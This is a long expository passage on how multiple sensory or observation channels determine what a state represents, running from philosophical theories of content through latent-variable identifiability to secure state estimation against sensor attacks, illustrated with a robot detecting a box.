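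Lloyd might answer that light reaching two detectors is two events. Aizawa replies that the phrase "light passing from O to T₁ and T₂" has none of the marks by which Lloyd recognises artificial events, such as a plural noun. This reply is weak because "two beams of light" describes the same thing and is plural. But Aizawa also mentions the light a thousandth of a millimetre from the lamp's surface. The two beams have not yet separated there, so this light is one event if the lamp's shining is, and it is just as probable as the shining. Adding a detector can rule out causes that affect only one detector, but it can't rule out this light, because both detectors depend on it.

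Lloyd's rule also has trouble choosing between descriptions of the same object. In a Squint that hunts cardinals, r might mean "physical object", because a physical object is at least as probable, given r, as a bird. If the rule compares only specific candidates, it favours whatever is easiest to see. Male cardinals are brighter than females, and large, close ones fill more of the visual field, so r would mean "large male cardinal two feet away", and Squint would be in error every time it caught and ate a female.

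Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, find a similar fault in more recent theories that use probabilities without requiring several channels. In Marius Usher's version, a state Rᵢ represents Sᵢ if two conditions hold for every rival:

P(Rᵢ | Sᵢ) > P(Rᵢ | Sⱼ) and P(Sᵢ | Rᵢ) > P(Sᵢ | Rⱼ).

The first condition is that Sᵢ triggers the state more dependably than any other cause does. The second is that Rᵢ is better evidence of Sᵢ than any other internal state is.

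Artiga and Sebastián apply this to the fusiform face area, a part of the brain that responds strongly to faces. Cells in the thalamus, an earlier stage of visual processing, are also active when a face is in view. Activity in the face area normally depends more closely on those cells than on faces, so the theory implies that the face area represents the thalamus. They call this the wrong distality attribution problem. The theory does single out one link in the causal chain, but that link is too close to the face area.

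Chris Eliasmith, who holds a related theory, proposed that a state cannot represent any cause connected to it by an internal computation. Artiga and Sebastián object that this rule still allows a state to represent nearer causes outside the body, such as light, and wrongly excludes cases in which one part of the brain represents another. The rule may also be circular, since many people define computations as operations on representations.

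Redundancy creates a separate difficulty for Usher's second condition. Suppose one network in the visual cortex and another in the auditory cortex both track an object as it passes behind a screen. If the object's path is 95% probable given the visual state and 93% probable given the auditory state, then under the condition only the visual state represents the path. But redundancy requires that two states can be about the same thing. Allowing ties would rarely help, because two different senses will seldom be equally accurate. Lloyd's theory avoids this problem because it ranks the possible causes of one state and doesn't compare different states with the same cause.

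### Animals that fake signals

Artiga and Sebastián also discuss the drone fly, a harmless insect that looks like a honeybee. Suppose a predator's "bee" state occurs in 60% of its encounters with each insect, and 60% of the insects it meets are drone flies. When the state occurs, the insect is a drone fly 60% of the time. If the state is about whatever is most probable when it occurs, it is about drone flies. But then it is hard to explain why the predator refuses to eat an insect that would make a good meal.

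In Kim Sterelny's theory of how minds evolved, this kind of deception is the reason for having several channels. *The Natural History of Desire* (Spurrett, 2015) explains that Sterelny begins with detection systems, in which one cue triggers one response. For example, a cockroach runs when it feels a gust of air, which may come from a striking toad. Such systems need few resources and work well where cues are dependable, but other animals can exploit them. Some predators copy fireflies' mating flashes and eat the fireflies that approach. Certain beetles live in ants' nests by imitating the ants' chemical signals.

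Sterelny calls an environment informationally transparent if simple cues reliably indicate what matters to the animal, and translucent if they don't. It is hostile if other organisms make the cues unreliable. In translucent and hostile environments, selection may favour robust tracking, which combines several cues. For example, to tell their own eggs from those that cuckoos lay in their nests, reed warblers use an egg's size, colour, shape and time of appearance, and whether they have recently seen a cuckoo nearby. A cuckoo's egg can evolve to look like the warbler's own, but its appearance doesn't affect whether the warbler saw the cuckoo.

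Browne, in *The Evolution of the Human Mind*, says the advantage is that an animal can fall back on other channels when something damages or subverts one of them. This is a sound argument for having more channels, but it concerns how well an animal tracks a cuckoo's egg, not what makes its internal state about the egg. Sterelny once made a stronger claim. In essays he collected in 2001, he treated tracking by several channels as the difference between representing something and merely detecting it. According to Sneddon (2001), in *The Evolution of Agency and Other Essays*, Sterelny then conceded that this way of drawing the distinction was somewhat arbitrary. Sneddon agrees, and advises readers to value the contrast between fragile and robust tracking without treating it as a test for representation.

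### A second observer

Donald Davidson thought the second route had to run through another creature. In *The second person*, he asks how many people there must be for anyone to speak a language, and answers with the example of a child learning the word "table". The child responds in similar ways to tables, and we respond in similar ways both to tables and to the child's responses. We can then locate the cause of the child's response where the two lines of causation meet, at the table. Davidson called this triangulation and described it as a "three-way relation among two speakers and a common world" (quoted in James, *Triangulating Triangulation*). James notes elsewhere that the idea grew out of a dispute with W. V. O. Quine about where to locate the stimulus that gives a simple observation sentence its meaning.

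Triangulation excludes some of the nearer causes. Your retinal image and mine are separate events in separate heads, so neither can be the common cause of what we both say. But many common causes remain. Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, imagines two people watching television on a couch. The nearest common cause of their responses is the light in front of the screen. Earlier ones include the screen, the signal in the cable box and eventually the Big Bang. If we chose the nearest common cause, their thoughts would be about the light. Aizawa makes the same objection to Lloyd, but about detectors instead of people.

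It also isn't clear why the second observer has to be someone else. Ludwig reports that Claudine Verheggen, who defends a version of Davidson's view, argues that a lone creature can triangulate with itself. It can look at a table, turn away and look again, or see the table and then touch it. If all that matters is similar responses to a common cause, one creature with two senses can triangulate as well as two creatures can. In *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem*, Montminy also concludes that triangulation doesn't settle whether thoughts are about distant objects or patterns of stimulation.

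### What else a state needs

Verheggen thinks that what is missing is the concept of objectivity, a grasp of the difference between how things are and how one takes them to be. On her reading of Davidson, people acquire this concept by communicating. If a friend points at a hedgehog and says "rabbit", the most sensible interpretation may be that the friend has misjudged the animal, not that they use the word differently. Two lions watching one gazelle respond to a common cause but lack this concept, so their triangulation does not give them thoughts about the gazelle. Ludwig doubts that communication is the only source of the concept, since a person could also discover an error by rechecking a calculation that had caused trouble. Montminy thinks that Davidson's reasons show at most that a thinker must be capable of triangulating, not that it must already have done so.

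Aizawa thought that Lloyd's theory lacked an appeal to function, and that the 1988 version of Dretske's theory could solve the problems that defeat Lloyd's. Artiga and Sebastián also suggest function, because a state could have the function of representing a face even if it correlates better with something nearer. They acknowledge that someone still has to explain how function selects the right distance, which was the difficulty with Neander's toad. They add that if a state can represent something other than what it correlates with best, it is unclear what correlation contributes. Lloyd, by contrast, later argued in *Popping the Thought Balloon* that the concept of representation is itself a remnant of Descartes's picture of the mind.

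Sterelny also requires response breadth, meaning that the same state can lead to different behaviours. A warbler's egg-recognition system may combine five cues and still only control whether the bird rejects the egg. An animal that has noticed a predator, by contrast, might flee, approach it or carry on feeding while keeping watch. A state with both robust tracking and response breadth is a decoupled representation, which Sterelny considers similar to a belief.

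Sterelny also expects decoupled states to be more accurate. If a state only ever makes an animal flee, selection can favour many minor false alarms over a few fatal misses, but when a state guides many behaviours, no one kind of error is always minor. *Error management, reliability and cognitive evolution* (Autzen, 2017) partly supports this, but shows that the frequency of predators matters as well as the harm each error does. It compares a mechanism with 5% false alarms and 10% misses to one with 10% false alarms and 5% misses, in a model where a miss is much worse than a false alarm. The second mechanism does better when a predator is present half the time (an average payoff of 0.953 against 0.943), but the first does better when one is present 1% of the time (0.974 against 0.950).

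Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, proposes that a state is decoupled if it leads to different behaviour when combined with different motives. For example, an animal that sees a fruit tree goes into its shade if it is hot and climbs it if it is hungry. He thinks response breadth is the wrong test, because a monkey that hides from one eagle and only watches another may have two states, "eagle close" and "eagle far away", each with its own fixed response. Christensen (2009), in *The decoupled representation theory of the evolution of cognition*, argues that Sterelny's definition fails to capture belief-like states and that decoupled representation, properly understood, occurs throughout multicellular animals.

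If Papineau is right, a state becomes belief-like by being available to many motives, so having such a state does not determine which motive the animal has. Sterelny denies that his account of belief extends to desire. He expects internal signals of need to be trustworthy because one part of a body does not benefit from misleading another, and he thinks simple drives can account for much of an animal's motivation. An animal might therefore use many cues to find water while a single internal signal, thirst, makes it drink. Spurrett replies that there are limits to how transparent internal signals can be, and that an animal with belief-like states could benefit from tracking the value of different outcomes as systematically as it tracks the world.

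## When several observations identify one hidden cause

Lloyd's imaginary creature Squint needed its two detectors to indicate a lamp and not some other cause. Statisticians study a more general form of this problem. They ask whether only one account of the hidden cause fits the outputs of several channels, when those outputs are all they can observe.

### Shadows in a cube

In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach imagined people who live inside a huge cube with walls of translucent white cloth. Birds fly outside, and the sun casts their shadows on the ceiling. Mirrors cast a second set of shadows on a side wall. Repulsive forces keep the people away from the walls, so they never see a bird. Someone with a telescope notices that the shadows come in pairs. When a shadow on the ceiling wags its tail, a shadow on the wall does the same, and when one loses its tail in a fight, so does the other.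 Reichenbach thought this observer could reasonably infer that there are birds outside, each casting two shadows.

In a 2011 assessment, Elliott Sober found two arguments here. The first relies on the principle that evidence favours whichever hypothesis makes it more probable. Matching movements are very probable if one bird casts both shadows and very improbable if the spots move independently. But a sceptic can suppose that each spot on the ceiling somehow makes its partner on the wall move. This predicts the same shadows as the bird hypothesis, so the evidence favours neither. The second argument is Reichenbach's reply that whenever people in the cube had seen matching shadows before, a third body had cast them. Sober pointed out that this argument depends on how probable each hypothesis was to begin with. Its premise is also doubtful, because a mirror can make one spot cause the other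 by reflecting light from one screen onto another.

Sober's repair uses intervention, as when someone on a beach sees waves break and hears them crash. If they close their eyes, they still hear the waves, and if they block their ears, they still see the waves. Neither experience therefore causes the other, and a common cause is the natural explanation. The people in the cube can't run this test because they can't reach the walls. A robot can, by covering its camera and checking whether the reading on its scale changes.

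Even so, the common cause might not be outside the observer. A solipsist, who believes only their own experiences exist, could say their first experience of the beach caused all the later sights and sounds. A robot whose relay computer has hung is actually in this position, since its readings keep agreeing only because of an earlier message.

### The common-cause condition

Reichenbach later turned the inference into a general principle. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) explains, if events A and B are positively correlated and neither causes the other, the principle implies that they have an earlier common cause C. This cause makes each of them more probable, and it satisfies

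P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) P(B | C)

P(A and B | not C) = P(A | not C) P(B | not C).

So once we know whether C happened, A provides no further information about B. Reichenbach's example is a theatre company whose two leading actors usually eat together. Suppose the food is bad on 10% of nights, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after bad food and 0.1 otherwise. Each is then ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were unrelated, both would be ill on about 2.9% of nights, but both are ill on 7.3%, and the food accounts for the whole difference.

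For sensors, the condition is that the readings are independent given the hidden state, meaning that the sensors make their errors separately. This can fail even when the readings have a common cause. The encyclopedia describes Nancy Cartwright's imaginary factory, where a random process makes a useful chemical 80% of the time and releases a pollutant on exactly those occasions. Starting the process causes both, but they remain correlated even when we know it has started. Overlapping events, such as a dart landing in each of two overlapping regions of a board, are also correlated without any cause that would make them independent once known. Two programs that judge mostly the same pixels are like those regions, so the second adds little evidence about what is in front of the camera.

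### Two sensors and three

Suppose the box is in the bin in half of all episodes, and the robot's camera, scale and touch sensor each report "yes" or "no". A sensor's hit rate is the probability that it reports "yes" when the box is there, and its false-alarm rate is the probability that it reports "yes" when the box isn't. The camera, scale and touch sensor have hit rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and false-alarm rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. We can measure each sensor's quality by subtracting its false-alarm rate from its hit rate, which gives d₁ = 0.8, d₂ = 0.6 and d₃ = 0.4.

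An observer who sees only the reports doesn't know any of these figures. But the observer can calculate the covariance of each pair of sensors, which is the probability that both report "yes" minus what that probability would be if they were unrelated. If the sensors are independent given the state, and p is the probability that the box is in the bin, then

cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) = p(1 − p) dᵢ dⱼ.

This gives 0.12 for the camera and scale, 0.08 for the camera and touch sensor, and 0.06 for the scale and touch sensor. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third cancels out the quality of the scale and the touch sensor:

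(0.12 × 0.08) / 0.06 = 0.16 = p(1 − p) d₁².

With p = 0.5, this gives d₁ = 0.8, and the same calculation gives 0.6 and 0.4 for the other sensors. Each sensor reports "yes" half the time overall, so these values also determine its hit and false-alarm rates. The observer can therefore work out how accurate every sensor is without looking in the bin.

The observer doesn't need to know p in advance. Let T be the average product of the three sensors' deviations from their own means. Dividing T² by the product of the three covariances gives 1/(p(1 − p)) − 4. In this example T is zero, so p(1 − p) is 0.25 and p is 0.5.

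These figures also show how to weigh the reports. If all three sensors report "yes", the probability that the box is in the bin is about 99%. If the camera reports "yes" and the other two report "no", the probability is 49%, so the camera's report gets almost as much weight as the other two together.

With only the camera and the scale, the observer has one covariance, 0.12, and can conclude only that d₁d₂ = 0.48, even if p is known. The true values of 0.8 and 0.6 fit, but so do 0.96 and 0.5, and infinitely many other pairs. One of these pairs, 1 and 0.48, describes a world in which the hidden cause is the camera's report itself, so two channels can't rule out that possibility.

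The touch sensor rules out the possibility that the camera's report is itself the hidden state. When the camera reports "yes", the scale does so 74% of the time and the touch sensor 66% of the time. If the camera's report were the hidden state, the scale and the touch sensor would be independent given that report, and both would report "yes" in 48.8% of these episodes (0.74 × 0.66). Both do so in 51%, so the scale and touch sensor must have some connection that does not run through the camera.

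This partly answers the distality problem, and it also excludes some causes that are too far away. Suppose the robot commands its gripper to release the box, and the box sometimes bounces out. Knowing the command doesn't make the sensor readings independent, because they still tend to agree about whether the box stayed in. But the statistics can't separate the box from anything that always accompanies it. If all three sensors were cameras, the light just above the box's surface would fit as well as the box, as Aizawa argued against Lloyd. A scale and a touch sensor don't depend on that light, so in this case the variety of sensors favours the box.

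### How many channels are enough

The three-sensor calculation is a case of a theorem that Joseph Kruskal proved in the 1970s. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, applied it to a wide range of statistical models. Suppose there are r possible hidden states, which they call classes, and three channels that are independent given the class. Each channel has a table with one row per class, listing the probability of every possible reading. The Kruskal rank of a table is the largest number I such that every set of I rows is linearly independent, so that no row in the set is a weighted sum of the others. If the three ranks satisfy

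I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2,

and every class has a positive probability, only one set of probabilities fits the record, apart from the names of the classes.

With two classes, the right-hand side is 6. A yes/no sensor has rank 2 if its hit rate and false-alarm rate differ, so three such sensors just meet the condition. If one of them is useless, its two rows are identical, so its rank is 1 and the total falls to 5. The covariance calculation also fails in this case, because it would require dividing zero by zero. Two channels are never enough without further assumptions, however good they are.

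Swapping the two classes, along with the hit and false-alarm rates, leaves every prediction the same. So an observer can learn from the record that there are two states of the world, but not which one is "box in bin". To know that, the observer needs other information, such as that the sensors are right more often than wrong.

The number of channels needed grows slowly with the number of hidden states. Allman and colleagues showed that 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 yes/no channels are enough for r hidden states, where the brackets mean rounding up. Five channels are enough for four states, seven for eight and 21 for a thousand. The proof sorts the channels into three groups and treats each group as one channel with more possible readings. With four states and five channels, the groups are two pairs and a single channel, and their ranks of 4, 4 and 2 add up to the required 10. Fewer channels are needed when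 each has more than two possible readings. For example, three channels with ten readings each are enough for ten states.

Even when a record gives more independent numbers than a model has unknowns, it may not determine their values. Allman and colleagues cite a model with three classes and four yes/no channels. It has 14 unknowns and the record gives 15 independent numbers, but infinitely many sets of values still fit. Their own guarantees are generic, meaning they can fail only for a vanishingly small part of the possible values, such as those where two classes produce exactly the same readings. The guarantees also assume that the number of classes is known and that the record is long enough to give exact probabilities.

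Repeated readings from one sensor can replace extra sensors. In a hidden Markov model, the state changes at random, with probabilities that depend only on the present state, and a sensor gives a noisy reading at each moment. Given the state at the second of three consecutive moments, the three readings are independent. The theorem then shows that one yes/no sensor, read three times in a row, is generically enough to identify a two-state process. One camera can therefore replace three channels, but only if its errors are independent from one reading to the next. A photograph in front of the lens violates this condition because it produces the same error in every frame.

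### Recovering the lighting instead of the box

Shared errors can make the calculation identify the wrong thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that when two events have two common causes, they usually remain correlated after we account for only one of the causes. Suppose the robot has two cameras and a scale, and glare on the bin in bright light can make both cameras report a box that isn't there. In dim light with no box, each camera reports "yes" 10% of the time. A box raises that rate by 20 percentage points, and bright light raises it by 60. The light is bright half the time, regardless of where the box is. The scale is the same as before.

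The cameras have a covariance of 0.10 with each other, and each has a covariance of 0.03 with the scale. An observer who assumes a single hidden yes/no state would calculate the figures in the middle column below. In the right-hand column, a touch sensor replaces one of the cameras.

| Channel | True quality for detecting the box | Calculated from two cameras and a scale | Calculated from a camera, a scale and a touch sensor |
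|---|---|---|---|
| Each camera | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Scale | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| Touch sensor | 0.40 | not used | 0.40 |

With two cameras and a scale, the hidden state that the observer recovers is mostly the lighting. When both cameras report "yes", the light is bright 93% of the time, but the box is in the bin only 64% of the time. The scale is by far the best of the three sensors at detecting the box, but it looks like the worst because it disagrees with the cameras. The observer can't detect this mistake from the record, because the model has seven unknowns and can exactly fit the seven independent numbers that three yes/no sensors supply.

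Replacing one camera with the touch sensor solves the problem without increasing the number of sensors. The light then affects only one sensor, so its effect is ordinary noise. Keeping all four sensors would also reveal the mistake. If one yes/no state explained all the correlations, the covariance between the two cameras times the covariance between the scale and the touch sensor would equal the covariance between one camera and the scale times the covariance between the other camera and the touch sensor. Here the first product is 0.006 and the second is 0.0006.

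A shared cable can have the same effect as the light. If it often cuts out and every sensor then reports "no", the state that best explains their agreement may be whether the cable is working. A fourth sensor on the same cable would not help much. The calculations also assume that no one chooses the errors to deceive, so sensors under an adversary's control need a different analysis.

### Learning what several channels share

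A camera image contains millions of numbers, so a robot has to learn which of its features matter. Researchers call each observation channel a view, and they ask whether a learning system that compares several views will recover the variables the views share.

Canonical correlation analysis, which Harold Hotelling introduced in 1936, finds a weighted sum of one view's measurements that correlates as strongly as possible with a weighted sum of another's. Newer versions replace the weighted sums with neural networks. Karakasis and Saad (2026) warn in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* that a high correlation after such a transformation doesn't necessarily show that the views share anything real, because a sufficiently flexible transformation can create the correlation itself. Showing that they do requires an identifiability theorem, a proof that under stated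 conditions the result must be the shared variables.

*Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) proves a general theorem of this kind. It assumes that the world has hidden variables z₁, …, z_N, which may influence one another, and that each view is a function of some of them. For example, a patient's X-ray, MRI scan and blood sample depend on different but overlapping aspects of the patient's health. The variables shared by all the views in a set are called the set's content. The paper's running example has six variables and four views. The first two views share four variables, and all four views share only two.

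For each view, a neural network called an encoder turns the data into a short list of numbers. For two views, training minimises

E‖g₁(x₁) − g₂(x₂)‖ − H(g₁(x₁)) − H(g₂(x₂)),

where g₁ and g₂ are the encoders, E is the average over episodes and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out an encoder's outputs are. The first term pushes the encoders to agree, so they have to drop anything that only one view contains. Two encoders that always output zero would also agree perfectly, and the entropy terms prevent this.

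The theorem is that encoders that minimise this quantity recover the content "up to a smooth bijection". Their output ĉ equals h(c), where c is the true content and h is some smooth function that can be reversed. The output contains all of the information about the content and nothing else, but its individual components need not correspond to coordinates that a person would recognise. If two cameras share only the box's position, given by coordinates a and b, the encoders might output a + b and a − b, or some much more complicated pair.

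In simulations with independent variables, Yao and colleagues could predict the content almost perfectly from the learned numbers and could not predict the other variables at all. But the theorem has strict conditions. Each view has to determine every variable it depends on, without noise. A camera view that depends on the box's position would break this condition whenever the gripper hid the box. The variables also have to be continuous, whereas "in the bin or not" has two values. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that discrete variables and limited data are gaps between their theory and practice, and they address these gaps only with experiments.

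Content is whatever the views share. If two cameras work under one lamp, the lamp's brightness is part of the content, and the theorem guarantees that the encoders will preserve it. If a scale is added as a third sensor, brightness is no longer part of what all three share, because the scale's reading doesn't depend on it. Yao and colleagues also prove that if two blocks of variables are recoverable, so is their overlap. Recovering the part of one block that lies outside the other requires that part to be independent of the overlap.

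Later papers make different assumptions and recover different amounts of information about the shared variables. *Provable Subspace Identification of Nonlinear Multi-view CCA* (2026) covers two or more views, each produced by mixing the shared variables, adding noise private to that view, and then distorting the result. The exact mixing weights can't be identified, so the paper aims to recover the space that the shared variables span rather than each variable.

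*Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing* (Benhamza, Clausel and Tami, 2026) gives a stronger result. Under its conditions, each learned coordinate corresponds to one true variable, up to a smooth reversible change of scale, so a coordinate could be a³ + a but not a + b. This holds for the variables private to each view as well as the shared ones. The result requires sparse causal links among the variables and no causal links between the private variables of different views. Those private variables must also be independent given the shared variables. A dip in the power supply that upset both the camera's exposure and the scale's calibration could break this last condition.

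### Natural latents and translation between models

Even when two agents make the same predictions, they may describe the hidden causes differently. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be sure that a variable in its model is also present, perhaps in another form, in the other agent's model. They call the agents Alice and Bob and consider two observations, X₁ and X₂. A latent variable Λ, meaning an unobserved quantity in a model, is natural if it satisfies two conditions:

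- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to determine Λ, and so is X₂.

Mediation is the common-cause condition again, and redundancy is an additional, much stricter requirement. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to meeting both. We can measure the temperature precisely from any fair-sized portion of the gas, and once we know it, the motions of molecules in one portion give almost no further information about those in a distant portion.

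Their first theorem is that any variable satisfying mediation determines any variable satisfying redundancy. The mediating variable contains everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. The redundant variable can be worked out from either observation alone, so it is part of what they share, and the mediating variable must contain it.

The result about translation concerns Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂ and each have a latent variable that satisfies mediation. Alice can guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers is natural. If hers is natural, the guarantee follows directly from the first theorem. Conversely, suppose she has the guarantee. Bob could have chosen X₁ as his variable, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁, so Alice's variable must be a function of X₁. By the same argument it must be a function of X₂, so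 it satisfies redundancy. Bob's choice of X₁ corresponds to the earlier case of two sensors, where the hidden state could have been the camera's own report.

Exact redundancy is rare. Karakasis and Saad describe a measure, introduced by Gács and Körner in 1973, of the information two variables share in the strict sense that it can be computed from either one alone. This measure is zero for most distributions of practical interest. Wentworth and Lorell therefore prove approximate versions of their theorem, which measure error as the remaining uncertainty in bits. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. Whether heads or tails was more common in the first batch can be inferred from either batch, with an average remaining uncertainty of at most 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty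 about the answer.

Adding sensors can bring a state closer to being a natural latent. There is initially one bit of uncertainty about whether the box is in the bin. One camera report leaves 0.47 bits, and one scale report leaves 0.72, so neither report alone comes close to determining the state, as redundancy requires. But suppose there are two groups of nine sensors, each sensor is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The reports from either group alone leave only about 0.005 bits, so "box in bin" is very nearly a natural latent over the two groups. If all eighteen sensors were cameras under the same flickering lamp, the lamp's brightness could also become part of the natural latent.

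The guarantee has limits for a person and a robot. Some pairs of observations have no natural latent, and a learned system might not contain any variable that satisfies mediation. The person and the robot must also agree about the probabilities. Someone who knows that people sometimes hang photographs in front of cameras will expect the camera and the scale to disagree more often than a robot that has never encountered a photograph will. The theorem shows that a translation exists but doesn't provide it, and Wentworth and Lorell note that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

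### The same model with different goals

All of these results concern what an agent can represent, not what it wants. They show that an agent could recover a variable from the probabilities of various readings, and their proofs don't involve rewards or preferences. Researchers have also proved that sufficiently general agents must contain models of the world, but agents with many different goals could use the same model.

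## How many faulty sensors redundancy can tolerate

The calculation that recovered each sensor's accuracy from three channels relied on the sensors making random errors independently. Redundancy means several channels carry information about the same state, and the simplest way to use it is to take a vote. How much the vote helps depends on how many channels can be wrong at once and whether someone is choosing the errors.

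### Majority votes and shared faults

Suppose that each sensor on the bin is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, and that the robot believes the majority. With three sensors, the majority is wrong when two or all three of them are wrong:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

Suppose a common-cause fault, such as a failing power supply, also makes all the sensors wrong at once in 5% of episodes. If the vote's error rate is m without this fault, it is 0.05 + 0.95m with it.

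| Number of sensors | Vote wrong, independent errors only | Vote wrong, with the 5% common-cause fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 5.8% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 5.1% |

No number of sensors can bring the error rate in the last column below 5%, but halving the chance of the shared fault lowers it to 3.3% with five sensors.

Testing the sensors one at a time does not reveal a shared fault. Suppose each sensor is wrong 10% of the time, and a shared fault causes half of those errors. Each sensor would get the same test result as if its errors were independent, but a majority vote of three sensors would be wrong 5.8% of the time instead of 2.8%.

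A shared fault also makes agreement weaker evidence. When three sensors with independent errors all agree, they are wrong only about 0.14% of the time. With the 5% shared fault from the table, that rises to 6.9%, and to 12% for nine sensors. Nine sensors with independent errors would all be right in only 39% of episodes, so perfect agreement among nine is partly a sign of the shared fault.

### When an attacker chooses the errors

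Control engineers study a harder case, called secure state estimation, in which an attacker can make some of the sensors report anything. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013) cites earlier work that showed how to falsify the speed measurements of a car's anti-lock brakes so that the driver loses control.

*Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of three sensors that measure a single number. If there is no noise and an attacker controls one sensor, the other two agree and the majority is right. An attacker who controls two sensors can make them agree on a false number.

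In the general problem, the state x is a list of numbers that changes according to a known rule, and each sensor reports some combination of them:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + a(t).

Here u is the control input, y is the list of readings and a is what the attacker adds to them, which is zero for every sensor the attacker doesn't control. Without an attack, the system is observable if the readings over time determine the state. For example, the state of a box sliding along a conveyor at constant speed is its position and speed. Two readings from a position sensor at different times determine both, but readings from a speed sensor never determine where the box is.

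Shoukry and Tabuada call a system s-sparse observable if it remains observable after the removal of any s sensors. They prove that an observer can always recover the state despite s attacked sensors if and only if the system is 2s-sparse observable.

The number is 2s because the observer doesn't know which sensors to distrust. Suppose two different states could explain the same readings, each with its own set of at most s attacked sensors. Together the two sets contain at most 2s sensors. All the other sensors are unattacked under both explanations, so their readings are consistent with both states, and the system is not observable without the sensors in the two sets. Conversely, if removing some 2s sensors makes two states indistinguishable, the attacker can take control of s of them and make them give the readings the other state would produce. The observer then can't tell which half of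 the 2s sensors is giving false readings.

On the conveyor, five position sensors are 4-sparse observable, because any one of them is enough, so the system can tolerate two attacked sensors. With two position sensors and three speed sensors, it can't tolerate one attacked sensor. If the attacker adds a metre to every reading from one position sensor, both position sensors still indicate the same speed, and there is no way to tell which position is right. Using different kinds of sensors protects against a photograph that fools only cameras, but one sensor can correct another only about something they both measure.

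Recovery is impossible once the attacker controls at least half of the sensors, because removing twice that many leaves none. Shoukry and Tabuada credit this limit to earlier work, including Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi's *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (2012). That paper also shows that if a controller can use the sensor readings to keep a system stable despite the attacks, then the state can also be recovered from those readings. A controller therefore can't avoid the limit by acting on the readings without estimating the state.

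Definitions of sparse observability vary. *Secure State Estimation* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015), an earlier version of the paper with the three-sensor example, defines it by how many sensors are enough to determine the state, not how many the system can lose. Under that definition, the five position sensors would be 1-sparse observable. Lee, Shim and Eun (2018), in *On Redundant Observability*, use Shoukry and Tabuada's definition but call the property redundant observability.

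Lee and colleagues also prove that an observer can correct q false sensors exactly when it can detect 2q of them. Detection means noticing that something is wrong, without necessarily knowing what. With five position sensors, an observer can detect up to four false ones but correct only two. A robot that can stop and call an engineer therefore needs less redundancy than one that must keep working.

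An attacker who controls fewer than half of the sensors can still keep the observer from identifying the state. In another example from Mishra and colleagues, four of five sensors give different readings depending on which of two states the system is in, and the fifth gives the same reading in both. The attacker makes two of the four give the readings for the wrong state. Two sensors then match each state and the fifth matches both, so the observer can't tell which state is the true one.

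Real sensors are also noisy, so even unattacked ones seldom agree exactly. Mishra and colleagues make a separate estimate from each group of sensors that might be entirely unattacked, then look for a group whose readings stay consistent with its own estimate over a long period. In a simulation with five sensors, two of them attacked, only the unattacked group passed this test out of ten candidates. With fifteen sensors, five of them attacked, there are 3,003 groups to consider.

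In *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025) instead have a controller choose an action that is safe in every state consistent with the readings. This can keep a machine safe even if the controller never determines the machine's true state. But a training algorithm couldn't use this method to determine whether the box was in the bin, and therefore whether to reward the robot.

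### A claim that the limit is too strict

Liu (2025), in *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks*, argues that the classical condition is stricter than necessary and that s-sparse observability is enough to correct attacks on s sensors. If so, six sensors that could each determine the state alone would tolerate attacks on five of them instead of two.

Liu's first theorem proves the weaker result that at least one of several candidate states is right. An observer gets these candidates by leaving out each possible set of s sensors in turn and working out the state from the rest. One of those sets contains all the attacked sensors, so leaving it out gives the right state. But the theorem doesn't show which candidate that is, and Liu acknowledges that an observer can't identify it if it appears only once. In Tan and colleagues' version of the result, s-sparse observability guarantees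 that only finitely many states fit the readings, but it takes 2s-sparse observability to guarantee that only one does.

Liu finds the system's true state by looking for estimates that agree with each other, or that keep following the system's dynamics from one step to the next. In one example, each of six sensors alone gives an estimate, and an attacker feeds unrelated signals to four of them. The two unattacked sensors agree and the four attacked ones all give different estimates, so the observer finds the true state.

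The method works here because the attacker didn't coordinate the false readings. Liu thinks coordinating them would be very hard, since the attacker would have to know the details of the system and solve equations to choose each reading. But the classical theorems assume an attacker who knows the system, and sometimes the attack is easy. On a conveyor with six position sensors, the attacker could add one metre to every reading from four of them. Those four would agree with each other and fit the motion of a real box, so a majority vote would reject the two correct sensors.

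The classical limit therefore still holds in the worst case, but Liu's methods are useful against careless attackers and unrelated faults. An attacker doesn't need to be clever to coordinate false readings, since a photograph large enough to cover four cameras gives them all matching false images.

Both the classical results and Liu's assume that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout. *Sparsity in control problems* (2026) defends this assumption by arguing that taking over a sensor is slow compared with estimating the state, and that an attacker who controls a sensor will probably keep it.

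### Rewards that are wrong in some situations

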